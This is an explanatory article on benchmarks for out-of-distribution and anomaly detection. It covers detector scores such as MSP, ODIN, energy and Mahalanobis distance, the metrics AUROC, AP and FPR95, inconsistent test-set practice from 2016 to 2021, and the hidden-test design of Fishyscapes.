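# Shared benchmarks and challenges for anomaly and out-of-distribution detection

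## What the benchmarks test and how detectors are scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising when an input to a machine-learning model is unlike the model's training data. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which assign every input to one of a fixed list of classes, even if it belongs to none of them. An OOD detector used alongside a classifier gives each input a number, called the detection score, and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. Since 2019, research groups have run public benchmarks to compare these detectors. Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan test whether detectors can find unknown objects in pictures of roads, and OpenOOD evaluates whole-image detectors with a common procedure.

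A classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs has to label an aeroplane as one or the other. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to explain why a model's confidence is a poor way to detect unfamiliar inputs. If the aeroplane happens to share a feature that separates cats from dogs, the model can label it with high confidence even though it looks like neither. Such overconfidence is easy to produce. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), when given random noise, a network that reads handwritten digits assigned its chosen digit an average probability of 91%.

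Safety researchers took an early interest in anomaly detection. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) raised the concern that systems carry old habits into new situations without any sign of doubt. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones, and is often highly confident in its mistakes. A cleaning robot that has learned to use harsh chemicals on factory floors could do a lot of damage in an office. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini et al., 2021) described detectors as serving human operators, like those of nuclear plants and aircraft carriers, who need warning of hazards. These operators need high recall (the detector catches nearly all real anomalies) and few false alarms, since people who hear too many alarms stop reacting to them. The paper also said detectors should flag misuse, because malicious users have a reason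 to try things nobody has seen before.

### What counts as out-of-distribution

In-distribution (ID) data are the same kind of data, with the same classes, as the training set. An input can differ from them in two ways. Under semantic shift, the content is new, as with the aeroplane. Under covariate shift, the class is familiar but looks different, as with a dog in a cartoon, in fog or photographed with another camera. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) describe both shifts in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* using the joint distribution P(X, Y) of inputs X and labels Y. Covariate shift changes P(X) but not the set of labels, while semantic shift changes both P(Y) and P(X).

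In most of the benchmarks, a detector should flag only semantic shift. As Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a blurry image of a dog still shows a dog, and the classifier should label it "dog".

Outliers also vary in difficulty. A near-OOD outlier resembles the training data, as a wolf would for the cat-and-dog classifier, while an aeroplane would be far-OOD. Zhang and colleagues sort the outliers for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes such as birds and trucks, by content. The near outliers are photographs of other objects, and the far outliers are digits, textures and scenery. ImageNet is a much larger collection, and they found its 1,000 classes too varied to sort outliers this way without ambiguity, so they grouped its outlier sets by how badly existing detectors did on them. For ImageNet, "near" therefore means difficult rather than similar,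 and detectors do worse on the near group by construction.

Several other fields work on closely related tasks. Both Yang and colleagues and Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*) complained that these fields have little contact with one another. Misclassification detection looks for mistakes on familiar inputs, such as a terrier that the classifier labels a cat. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated this as a separate problem from OOD detection but used the same score for both. This creates a conflict, because flagging the mislabeled terrier for low confidence is correct in misclassification detection but a false alarm in OOD detection.

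Open-set recognition requires a system to reject unknown classes and classify known ones correctly. Yang and colleagues consider it the same problem as OOD detection for classifiers, though the term OOD detection covers a wider range of tasks and methods. Anomaly detection treats all normal data as one group, so the system doesn't have to distinguish between normal classes such as cats and dogs. In factory inspection, it deals with covariate shift, since a scratched part is still the same kind of part. Li and colleagues add that an anomaly can be a rare member of the training distribution, whereas an OOD input comes from a different distribution.

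Not all researchers use these terms this way. Those who work on road scenes call their task anomaly segmentation, which means marking the pixels that belong to an unknown object, but their anomalies are semantic outliers. For example, *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) does not count a car in a novel colour as an anomaly.

### Scores from a trained classifier

Most of the standard detectors are post-hoc methods: they compute a score from a classifier that somebody has already trained, and leave the classifier as it was. Two places in the network supply the raw material. The last layer produces one number per class, the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$ for $K$ classes. The layer before it produces a long vector of features $h(x)$, the network's internal description of the image. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

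$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The simplest detector is Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline, the maximum softmax probability (MSP). With the sign chosen so that a higher $S$ means a more anomalous input, it is

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = -\max_k p_k(x)$$

The intuition is that classifiers tend to be less sure of unfamiliar inputs. The probability can be inaccurate, as long as it is lower for outliers than for normal inputs more often than not.

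Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, widened the gap with a method they named ODIN. It divides every logit by a constant $T$, the temperature, before the softmax, and it nudges each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the winning probability:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log \max_k p_k(x;T)\big), \qquad S_{\text{ODIN}}(x) = -\max_k p_k(\tilde{x};T)$$

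The same nudge tends to raise confidence more for a familiar image than for an outlier. In one test, with CIFAR-10 as the known data, crops from Tiny ImageNet as outliers, and the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, the share of outliers wrongly accepted fell from 34.7% to 4.3%. That result somewhat overstates the method's performance, because Liang and colleagues picked $T$ and $\varepsilon$ using 1,000 held-out images from the same outlier collection, which a deployed system would not have.

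The maximum logit skips the softmax altogether:

$$S_{\text{logit}}(x) = -\max_k f_k(x)$$

*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed scoring inputs by their largest logit, rather than their largest softmax probability, for classifiers with hundreds of classes. Softmax probabilities have to add up to 1, so a classifier that knows dozens of dog breeds may split its probability among several of them, which makes an ordinary photograph look anomalous. Logits don't have this constraint. With the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the change raised the average AUROC (the chance that a random outlier gets a more anomalous score than a random normal input) only from 90.08% to 90.22%. With Places365, a collection of 365 kinds of scene, the average rose from 76.0% to 85.8%. Most of that gain came from computer-generated blobs and from textures.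 On photographs of unfamiliar scenes, AUROC rose only from 61% to 64%.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, combine all the logits into one quantity, the energy:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)}$$

Training lowers the energy of training inputs, so a high energy suggests an unfamiliar input. The largest logit dominates the sum in the energy formula, so the energy is a smoothed version of the negative maximum logit.

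The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the maximum logit and the energy can separate images that it can't. Suppose a cat photograph gets the logits 4 and 1, and the aeroplane gets 1 and −2. The difference is 3 both times, so both images get a maximum probability of 0.95. But their maximum logits are 4 and 1, and their energies are −4.05 and −1.05. Liu and colleagues found a real pair of images like this, with softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

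*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) scores each input by the average gap between the largest logit and all the others, based on the observation that outliers tend to produce flatter sets of logits. ODIN's temperature step has nearly the same effect when $T$ is large, since the softmax then depends almost entirely on that average gap. In the cat-and-aeroplane example, the gap is 3 for both images, so this score would miss the aeroplane too.

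Other detectors use the features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, average the training features of each class to get a centre $\mu_c$, estimate one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for the spread around the centres, and measure how far an input lies from the nearest centre. The measure is the (squared) Mahalanobis distance:

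$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c \, (h(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x) - \mu_c)$$

Because of $\Sigma^{-1}$, distance counts for less in directions where normal features vary more. The formula alone accounts for only part of the method's success. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and photographs of house numbers (SVHN) as outliers, a detector set to accept 95% of normal images caught 32% of the outliers using the softmax and 55% using the formula. It reached 96% only after Lee and colleagues added an ODIN-style nudge and combined scores from several layers of the network.

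The Mahalanobis distance assumes that the features of each class form a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test on their features and found that they did not. Their alternative scales each feature vector to length 1 and measures the distance to the $k$-th closest training example:

$$S_{k\text{NN}}(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert, \qquad z = h(x) / \lVert h(x) \rVert$$

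The nearest-neighbour score treats an input as suspicious if few training images lie close to it. With $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10, it let through an average of 29.15% of outliers across five outlier sets, against 37.94% for the Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis distance was better on three of the sets, but much worse on the other two.

Confidence scores and distance scores can fail on opposite kinds of input. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) shows this with two small two-dimensional datasets. In the first, the outliers lie far from both the training data and the boundary between the two known classes. A classifier is most confident far from that boundary, so the MSP gets an AUROC of 0%, while a distance score gets 100%. In the second, the outliers lie near the boundary, close to a few stray normal points, and the MSP gets 100% while the distance score gets 32.5%.

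### Outlier exposure

All these scores can work with a classifier that has only ever seen normal data. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, tried showing it some outliers during training. Their technique fine-tunes a classifier on two streams of images at once. On normal images the classifier goes on learning the right label. On the outliers it learns to spread its probability evenly, so that an aeroplane should come out as 50% cat and 50% dog. Training minimises

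$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\big[H(\mathcal{U}; p(x'))\big]$$

where $H$ is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution $\mathcal{U}$ and the classifier's output. This term is smallest when the output is uniform. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 for images. After the fine-tuning, the ordinary MSP does the detecting.

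For the CIFAR classifiers, the training outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of pictures from the web, with any images that also appear in CIFAR removed. The test outliers came from other sources. At a threshold that catches 95% of outliers, the share of normal images wrongly flagged fell from 34.9% to 9.5% on CIFAR-10, and from 62.7% to 38.5% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

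The method is useful only if it also helps the classifier detect kinds of outliers that nobody collected in advance. The paper's results on this are mixed. A classifier of house numbers trained with natural photographs as outliers also flagged emojis and letters of the alphabet. But when the training outliers were noisy, distorted images, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and did no better on new outliers than before. Variety in the training outliers seems to matter a great deal. Liu and colleagues later adapted the method by training the network to give normal images low energy and outliers high energy. On CIFAR-10 this reduced the share of outliers that the detector missed from 8.53% with the original method to 3.32%.

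### AUROC, average precision and FPR95

To flag anomalies from a detector's scores, someone has to pick a threshold, and the right one depends on how harmful misses and false alarms are. Researchers therefore mostly evaluate how well a detector ranks the inputs. Suppose a detector ranks ten images, four outliers and six normal ones, from most to least anomalous. Each row shows the result of flagging one image and all those ranked above it. Precision is the share of flagged images that are outliers.

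| Score | Image | Outliers caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | outlier | 1 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | normal | 1 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | outlier | 2 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 0.67 |
| 0.70 | outlier | 3 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 0.75 |
| 0.60 | normal | 3 of 4 | 2 of 6 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | normal | 3 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | outlier | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 0.57 |
| 0.30 | normal | 4 of 4 | 4 of 6 | 0.50 |
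| 0.20 | normal | 4 of 4 | 5 of 6 | 0.44 |
| 0.10 | normal | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 0.40 |

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of outliers caught against the share of normal images falsely flagged as the threshold moves. An easier way to get the same number is to count the pairs in which an outlier scores higher than a normal image. The four outliers and six normal images form 24 pairs. The outlier at 0.95 scores higher than all six normal images, the ones at 0.80 and 0.70 higher than five each, and the one at 0.40 higher than three. The total is 19 of 24 pairs, so the AUROC is 79%. Random scores would give 50%.

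Average precision (AP) is the mean of the precision at each outlier's row: (1.00 + 0.67 + 0.75 + 0.57) / 4 = 0.75. It estimates the area under the curve of precision against recall, so some authors call it AUPR or AuPRC. Random scores give an AP close to the share of outliers in the test, which is 0.40 here.

FPR95 is the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the outliers. With only four outliers, 95% means all of them, so the threshold has to drop to 0.40. That threshold also flags three of the six normal images, so the FPR95 is 50%. Without the outlier that scored 0.40, the FPR95 would be 17%.

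The literature uses the name FPR95 for two different quantities, depending on which class counts as positive. The outlier-exposure paper, Chan and colleagues and OpenOOD v1.5 count the outlier as positive, which gives the definition above. Liang and colleagues, Liu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues count the normal image as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of outliers that get through when the detector accepts 95% of normal images. In the ten-image example, accepting all six normal images means putting the threshold above 0.90, which lets three of the four outliers through. The same ten scores therefore have an FPR95 of 50% under the first definition and 75% under the second. Tajwar and colleagues, who also counted normal images as positive, renamed the outlier-exposure paper's FPR95 "FNR@95" and explained the clash in a note. Anyone who copies FPR95 figures from several papers into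 one table needs to check first which class each paper counts as positive.

AUROC is the same whichever class is treated as positive, because swapping the classes and reversing the scores leaves every pair in the same order, as Hendrycks and Gimpel showed. AP can change. In the example, it rises from 0.75 to 0.88 when the normal images are the positives.

The metrics can also rank detectors differently. When Liu and colleagues replaced the softmax score with the energy score on a CIFAR-10 classifier and used images of house numbers as outliers, FPR95 improved from 48.49% to 35.59%, but AUROC worsened slightly, from 91.89% to 90.96%.

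### Rare outliers

Suppose the ten-image test contained ten copies of every normal image, so that 4 outliers faced 60 normal images. The AUROC would still be 79% and the FPR95 still 50%, because both depend only on rates within each class. The AP would drop from 0.75 to 0.38, because there would be ten times as many false alarms for the same number of outliers.

This matters greatly on the road, because anomaly segmentation treats every pixel as a separate input and nearly all pixels are normal. Fishyscapes Lost and Found is a set of real street photographs with objects left on the road. In its validation data, Chan and colleagues count 0.23% of pixels as anomalous and 81.13% as normal. The rest are void pixels, which the evaluation leaves out. Out of every 10,000 pixels, then, 23 are anomalous and 8,113 are normal. A detector that catches 95% of the anomalous pixels and raises false alarms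 on 5% of the normal ones would flag about 22 anomalous pixels and 406 normal ones, a precision of about 5%.

This detector would have a very good AUROC. Any curve that passes through a 95% catch rate at 5% false alarms has an AUROC of at least 90%, which is "excellent" in Hendrycks and Gimpel's rough guide to AUROC values (a guide they call debatable). But the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.27% to be right about even half of the pixels it flags.

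This is why the road benchmarks rank by AP. Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019), in *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, rejected metrics based on the ROC curve as unsuitable for such unbalanced data and made AP the main criterion. They also report FPR95, because false alarms still matter in a safety-critical system that is set to miss very little. Chan and colleagues made the same choice.

AP and FPR95 can rank detectors differently here as well. On the Lost and Found validation data, the Mahalanobis distance had an AP of 32.9% and an FPR95 of 8.7%. SynBoost, which compares the scene with a synthetic reconstruction of it, had a better AP, 64.9%, but a worse FPR95, 30.9%. The pixels SynBoost scored as most anomalous were more often real anomalies, but it scored the last few percent of anomalous pixels lower than many normal ones. With its threshold set to catch 95% of anomalous pixels, it would flag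 about 115 normal pixels for each anomalous one it caught.

However, AP values can't be compared across datasets. In RoadAnomaly21, one of the SegmentMeIfYouCan datasets, the anomalies are much larger and take up 13.83% of the pixels, against 82.17% for normal regions. With the same 95% recall and 5% false-alarm rate, the imaginary detector would have a precision of 76% there instead of 5%.

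## 2016 to 2021: every paper chose its own test sets

For the first few years, researchers in OOD detection had no common test. They would train a classifier on a dataset such as CIFAR-10, treat the images of another public dataset as outliers, and measure how well the detection score separated the two. This took little work because nobody had to label the outliers, but it let whoever proposed a new detector choose the outliers it was tested on.

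Hendrycks and Gimpel started the practice in 2016. According to Salehi and colleagues, their paper coined the term "out-of-distribution detection" and reused existing datasets because earlier work on anomaly detection with deep classifiers had often relied on poor or proprietary data. The softmax baseline had an AUROC of 95% with CIFAR-10 as the known data and SUN, photographs of 397 kinds of scene, as outliers. It had an AUROC of 85% with handwritten digits as the known data and printed letters as outliers. Hendrycks and Gimpel offered these results for others to beat.

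Liang and colleagues tested ODIN on five sets of photographs and two kinds of random noise, and reported a new state of the art. For one CIFAR-10 network, the baseline's AUROCs ranged from 94.1% to 97.5%, and ODIN's from 98.2% to 100%. A year later, Lee and colleagues reported that their Mahalanobis detector beat ODIN in all 18 combinations of network, known data and outliers that they tested. In one, with CIFAR-100 as the known data and LSUN (another collection of scenes) as the outliers, ODIN caught 45.6% of the outliers and the Mahalanobis detector caught 90.9%, with both accepting 95% of normal images. For these headline figures, both groups tuned their detectors on images from the same outlier sets they tested on.

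ODIN helped much less in another experiment from the same paper. Liang and colleagues split CIFAR-100 at random, trained a network on 80 of the classes and used the other 20 as outliers. ODIN raised the AUROC from 76.6% to 77.8%. With crops from Tiny ImageNet as outliers, it raised the same network's AUROC from 83.4% to 96.2%. Liang and colleagues treated the split as an extreme case, in which detection should be very hard. Hendrycks and Gimpel had earlier found a similar problem with text. When they trained a classifier on 15 of the 20 topics in a collection of newsgroup posts, the baseline had an AUROC of only 75% on the other five, although it did much better on held-out topics in two sets of news stories.

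### Open-set recognition and its class splits

In open-set recognition, the normal test was to split one dataset, training on some of its classes and using the rest as unknowns. *OpenOOD* (2022), the paper on the first version of that benchmark, lists the usual splits: six known and four unknown classes for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10, 50 and 50 for CIFAR-100, and 20 and 180 for Tiny ImageNet. *C2AE* (2019) and *Class Anchor Clustering* (2020) both use this kind of test and average the results over five random splits. They also use two variants, CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50, in which four CIFAR-10 classes are known and 10 or 50 CIFAR-100 classes are unknown.

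The field has its own measure of how much of the test is unknown, called openness:

$$O = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2N_{\text{train}}}{N_{\text{target}} + N_{\text{test}}}}$$

Here $N_{\text{train}}$ is the number of classes in training, $N_{\text{target}}$ is the number the system has to recognise (equal to $N_{\text{train}}$ in these tests), and $N_{\text{test}}$ is the total number of classes in the test. Openness is zero when there are no unknown classes. It is $1 - \sqrt{12/16}$, or about 13%, when six of ten classes are known, and 57% for the Tiny ImageNet split.

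Scores on these splits were much lower than those in the OOD papers. *Revealing the Two Sides of Data Augmentation* (2024) lists an average AUROC of 89.5% for the C2AE method on CIFAR-10 and 74.8% on Tiny ImageNet. Another method from 2019, CROSR, scored 88.3% and 58.9%. ODIN scored 98.5% when Liang and colleagues used shrunken Tiny ImageNet images as outliers for CIFAR-10. The split probably explains much of the gap, but not all of it, because the networks and the number of known classes also differ. In a class split, the known and unknown images come from the same collection and have the same resolution and processing, so a detector can't use those to tell them apart.

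Researchers in out-of-distribution detection and open-set recognition seldom compared methods across the two fields. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) found that a well-trained ordinary classifier with the maximum logit as its score could match or beat the specialised open-set methods. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) ran leading methods from each field on the other's tests. The methods' results in the two settings were strongly correlated, so a good deal of the separate development was unnecessary.

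### The case for held-out classes

Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, argued that OOD researchers should hold out classes too, and stop using unrelated datasets as outliers. Their best evidence is a detector that is deliberately crude. It fits a mixture of three Gaussians to the pixel values in each colour channel of the CIFAR-10 images, and flags images whose pixels are unlikely under that mixture. It has no representation of shapes or objects. They ran it on the five sets of photographs from the ODIN paper:

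| Outliers for CIFAR-10 | Average precision of the pixel model |
|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 96.84% |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 99.03% |
| LSUN, cropped | 58.06% |
| LSUN, resized | 99.77% |
| iSUN, resized | 99.21% |
| One held-out CIFAR-10 class (average of ten) | 11.17% |

Random scores would get around 50% in the first five rows, where there are about as many outliers as normal images, and 10% in the last row. The pixel model is therefore almost perfect on four of the five dataset pairs, and hardly better than chance on a new kind of object from the same collection. The pair it fails on uses cropped LSUN pictures, but these are mostly patches of uniform colour and texture, and measuring how much edge an image contains is enough to get about 87.5%.

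This shows that a detector could get a near-perfect score on those tests without recognising anything, so the scores are poor evidence that a detector can spot unfamiliar objects. It doesn't prove that ODIN or the Mahalanobis distance succeeded by using pixel statistics.

Ahmed and Courville also objected that when two datasets differ in camera or image compression, these tests reward a detector for noticing a change that a classifier should tolerate. Which changes matter depends on the task. A bed in the middle of a kitchen is an anomaly for a system that classifies scenes, but a system that recognises objects should just label it a bed. Some of the outliers also belonged to classes that weren't new, since Tiny ImageNet contains dogs, cats, frogs and birds, which are all CIFAR-10 classes.

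Their alternative was based on uses such as a wildlife app shown an unrecorded species, or a diagnostic tool given a case of a new disease. For each class in a dataset, they trained a classifier without that class and tested whether the detector flagged it. They used CIFAR-10, STL-10 (a similar set of ten classes) and five narrow groups within ImageNet (hounds, cars, snakes, spiders and fungi). They reported average precision because anomalies are rare in these applications, and they tuned nothing on anomalies.

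On CIFAR-10, average scores fell to 34.9% for the softmax baseline and 36.6% for ODIN, against 10% for chance. The baseline scored 49% when deer were the missing class but only 14% for automobiles, perhaps because trucks were still among the known classes. On the spiders, the baseline averaged 21.2%, against 16.7% for chance.

Holding out classes doesn't remove every shortcut. Ahmed and Courville point out that most pictures of ringneck snakes show one in somebody's hand, and race cars are usually on race tracks, so a detector may react to the background. They wanted each class to serve as the anomaly in turn because a single fixed split might favour detectors that exploit one such quirk.

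They also warned that better classification may not improve detection. Masking a random patch near the centre of each training image raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 96.03% to 96.27%, while the baseline's average precision fell from 34.9% to 34.4%. That drop is smaller than the variation between their runs, so it is weak evidence. *Open-Set Recognition* later reported a strong correlation between accuracy on known classes and detection of unknown ones. Tajwar and colleagues found a clearer exception when they trained CIFAR-10 networks for between 50 and 500 epochs (passes through the data). Accuracy kept rising, but after 200 epochs the AUROC on pictures of house numbers tended to fall. Their outliers came from an unrelated dataset, so the correlation may well hold for class splits but not elsewhere.

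### Sixteen pairs under one procedure

In 2021 Tajwar and colleagues tested whether the claims of the baseline, ODIN and Mahalanobis papers held up when all the detectors ran under the same conditions. They used three known datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the house numbers in SVHN) and seven outlier datasets: those three plus CelebA (celebrity faces), STL-10, Tiny ImageNet and LSUN. Of the 21 combinations, they dropped three that paired a dataset with itself and two whose datasets had too many classes in common, such as CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which share nine of their ten classes, leaving 16 pairs.

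All the detectors used a 34-layer ResNet with standardised training, and in the main comparison none of them could tune on outliers. ODIN ran with a fixed temperature of 1,000 and without its small change to the input pixels. The Mahalanobis detector used only the second-to-last layer and also left the pixels unchanged. The comparison is fair for a user who has no outliers to tune on, but neither method ran in the form that had produced its published results.

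Tajwar and colleagues then repeated everything with a tenth of the training images. They also added their own distance method, POD, which averages the squared distances from an input to 20 training images of each class and takes the smallest average.

| Comparison by AUROC | All training images | A tenth of them |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN beats the softmax baseline | 14 of 16 pairs | 13 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis beats the softmax baseline | 14 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
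| Mahalanobis beats ODIN | 12 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| POD beats Mahalanobis | 4 of 16 | 10 of 16 |

No method won everywhere, and the ranking of ODIN and Mahalanobis reversed when the amount of training data changed. The ranking also reversed when both methods could be tuned on outliers, though less sharply (Mahalanobis won 11 times, then 6).

Tajwar and colleagues plausibly blame the covariance matrix that the Mahalanobis distance needs. If the network produces 512 features, as Lee and colleagues' ResNet did, the matrix has 131,328 separate entries to estimate from 5,000 images, a tenth of CIFAR-10's training set. POD needs no such matrix and overtook Mahalanobis when data were short, which fits the explanation. But the classifiers had also become much worse. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 79% to 37%, so all the detectors were working with poorer features.

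The win counts make the reversal look bigger than it was. Over the 16 pairs with a tenth of the data, ODIN's average AUROC was 77.8% and Mahalanobis's was 77.6%. Six of ODIN's 13 wins were on networks trained on house numbers, where the gap was about one point each time. Two of Mahalanobis's three wins were by very large margins. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and house numbers as outliers, for example, Mahalanobis scored 89.7% and ODIN scored 55.5%, barely better than chance.

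This may also explain a contradiction with Lee and colleagues, who had reported that their detector still performed well on CIFAR-10 with few training images. It did when the outliers were house numbers, but with celebrity faces as outliers it scored 65.9%, compared with 75.0% for ODIN.

### Why neither kind of score can always win

Tajwar and colleagues built their two toy datasets, on which the softmax and distance scores fail in turn, to show that these reversals can come from the geometry of the data. In both, a linear classifier separates the two known classes perfectly. For such a classifier, confidence depends only on the distance $d$ from the boundary between the classes:

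$$\max_k p_k(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a d}}$$

where $a$ is a positive constant. Confidence rises with $d$ and never comes down again, however far the point is from any training data.

In the first dataset, one class forms a tight cluster around (−10, −10) and the other around (−2, −2), so the boundary runs roughly midway between them, near (−6, −6). The outliers cluster around (6.5, 6.5), on the same side as the second class but about three times as far from the boundary. The classifier is therefore more confident about every outlier than about any normal point, which gives the softmax score an AUROC of 0%. Scoring points by their distance to the nearest training point gets 100%, because the outliers are about 12 units from the nearest class, while normal test points usually have a neighbour within a fraction of a unit.

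In the second dataset, the first class is a ring of nine points around (−5, −5) plus six stray points near (−0.8, −0.8). The second class is a ring of 15 points around (8, 8). The outliers are around (0, 0), in the gap between the stray points and the second ring. The boundary must also run through that gap, so the outliers are closer to it than any normal point is, which is why the softmax score achieves 100%.

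The nearest-neighbour distance gets only 32.5% here, which is worse than chance. Neighbours are about 1.7 units apart on the first ring and about 1.0 on the second, and half of all the normal points are held back for testing. A normal test point on a ring is therefore often further from its nearest training point than the outliers are from the strays (about 1.1 units).

The second example shows a weakness in one particular distance rule. When Tajwar and colleagues averaged the distances within each class and took the smaller average, as POD does, the strays had little effect and the AUROC rose from 32.5% to 100%. When they averaged over the two classes instead of taking the smaller average, the AUROC fell to 0%, because the outliers lie between the classes and are moderately close to both.

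A detector that combined the scores and flagged any point either close to the boundary or far from the training data would handle both toy datasets. It would miss a new class whose points fell on the first ring, between the training points, because they would be close to known data and far from the boundary. Any fixed rule treats some region as normal, and the definition of OOD detection doesn't specify where the outliers will be. A rule can do well only if the outliers that turn up fall outside the region it treats as normal.

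### Bad practice or too broad a task

Zhang and colleagues, who created OpenOOD v1.5, put more of the blame on researchers' habits. They charted the known and outlier datasets used in more than 100 papers from leading machine-learning and computer-vision conferences and found no consistent pattern. Several papers also used unrealistic or faulty test data, such as resized images with telltale artefacts. The inconsistency continued after the first version of OpenOOD came out in 2022.

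Zhang and colleagues name three faults. First, the terminology is confusing. Open-set recognition and OOD detection have essentially the same aim, but researchers develop and compare methods separately within each. Second, papers choose datasets inconsistently, which makes their results hard to compare. They say open-set papers were more consistent, but their tests were small. Third, some practices are erroneous, above all training or tuning a method on the outliers it will be tested on. Zhang and colleagues were promoting a common benchmark as the remedy, and their chart doesn't quantify the inconsistency, but the three early papers support much of their complaint.

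These faults explain why published scores were hard to compare, but not why the ranking of methods changes from one dataset to another. The ranking also changed in Tajwar and colleagues' experiments, where training was uniform and the main comparison used no outliers for tuning. Zhang and colleagues found no single winner among nearly 40 methods under their own protocol.

Some of the changes in rank are probably noise. With full training data, the gap between ODIN and Mahalanobis was under one point on nine of the 16 pairs, and each figure is an average of only three runs. On the other seven pairs, the gap was more than two points. Mahalanobis won five of these and ODIN won two. Both of ODIN's wins had CIFAR-100 as the known data and similar photographs of objects (CIFAR-10 and STL-10) as outliers. But Mahalanobis won by four points with CIFAR-10 as the known data and CIFAR-100 as outliers,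 so ODIN was not consistently better on near-OOD outliers.

So the task does seem too broad to have one best method, which makes the loose choice of test sets more harmful. Suppose a researcher picks three of the 16 pairs at random and runs both detectors with full training data. Mahalanobis wins on 12 pairs, so the chance that it wins all three is 220 in 560, or 39%. With a tenth of the data, the chance that ODIN wins all three is 51%. Two researchers could each honestly report that their method won every test, and reach opposite conclusions. A researcher who chooses the pairs after seeing the results has an even better chance of reporting a win on every test.

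Tajwar and colleagues suggested looking for narrower problems on which methods would rank consistently. Holding out classes is one way to narrow the problem, but Ahmed and Courville's results don't show that it makes rankings consistent. ODIN beat the softmax baseline on 15 of Ahmed and Courville's 20 held-out classes from CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which is no more consistent than its 14 wins in 16 on Tajwar and colleagues' unrelated datasets. Most of those differences were small as well. A test is more useful for choosing a detector if its known classes, outliers and amount of training data resemble those expected in use than if it relies on dataset pairs someone else chose.

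## 2019 to 2021: Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan set hidden tests for road scenes

In 2019, researchers began to build shared tests for the narrower problem of finding unknown objects in road scenes. Most of this work starts from Cityscapes, a set of street photographs from European cities labelled with 19 classes, such as road, car, person and sky. A semantic segmentation network trained on Cityscapes assigns one of these classes to every pixel of a new photograph. None of the classes is "tiger", so when Blum and colleagues gave a leading network a street scene with a tiger in it, the network labelled the animal a person with high confidence.

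Anomaly segmentation needs an anomaly score for every pixel. Most scores designed for whole images can be adapted, because a segmentation network produces logits for each pixel and a feature vector for each small patch, but they then need much more computation and memory. A single layer of Blum and colleagues' network, DeepLabv3+, can hold more than 10,000 feature vectors per image, and a nearest-neighbour score needs a search for each one. They could run this search for only one layer, and only among features from 1,000 of the 2,975 training images. ODIN's change to the input pixels needed more memory than their graphics cards had.

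### Keeping the outliers secret

If a benchmark's published outliers are dogs and sofas, a developer can train a network to recognise them, get a near-perfect score, and still have a detector that misses a mattress lying on the road. More generally, Blum and colleagues argue that when the normal data A and the outliers B are both public, the score doesn't show whether a method separates A from everything else or only from B. They regard a method that only separates A from B as overfitted, and don't count it as progress.

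Fishyscapes keeps most of its test data hidden. Participants get small labelled validation sets for tuning and submit an executable program, which the organisers run on the hidden images. The organisers can also run old programs on new images, which the developers could not have trained on.

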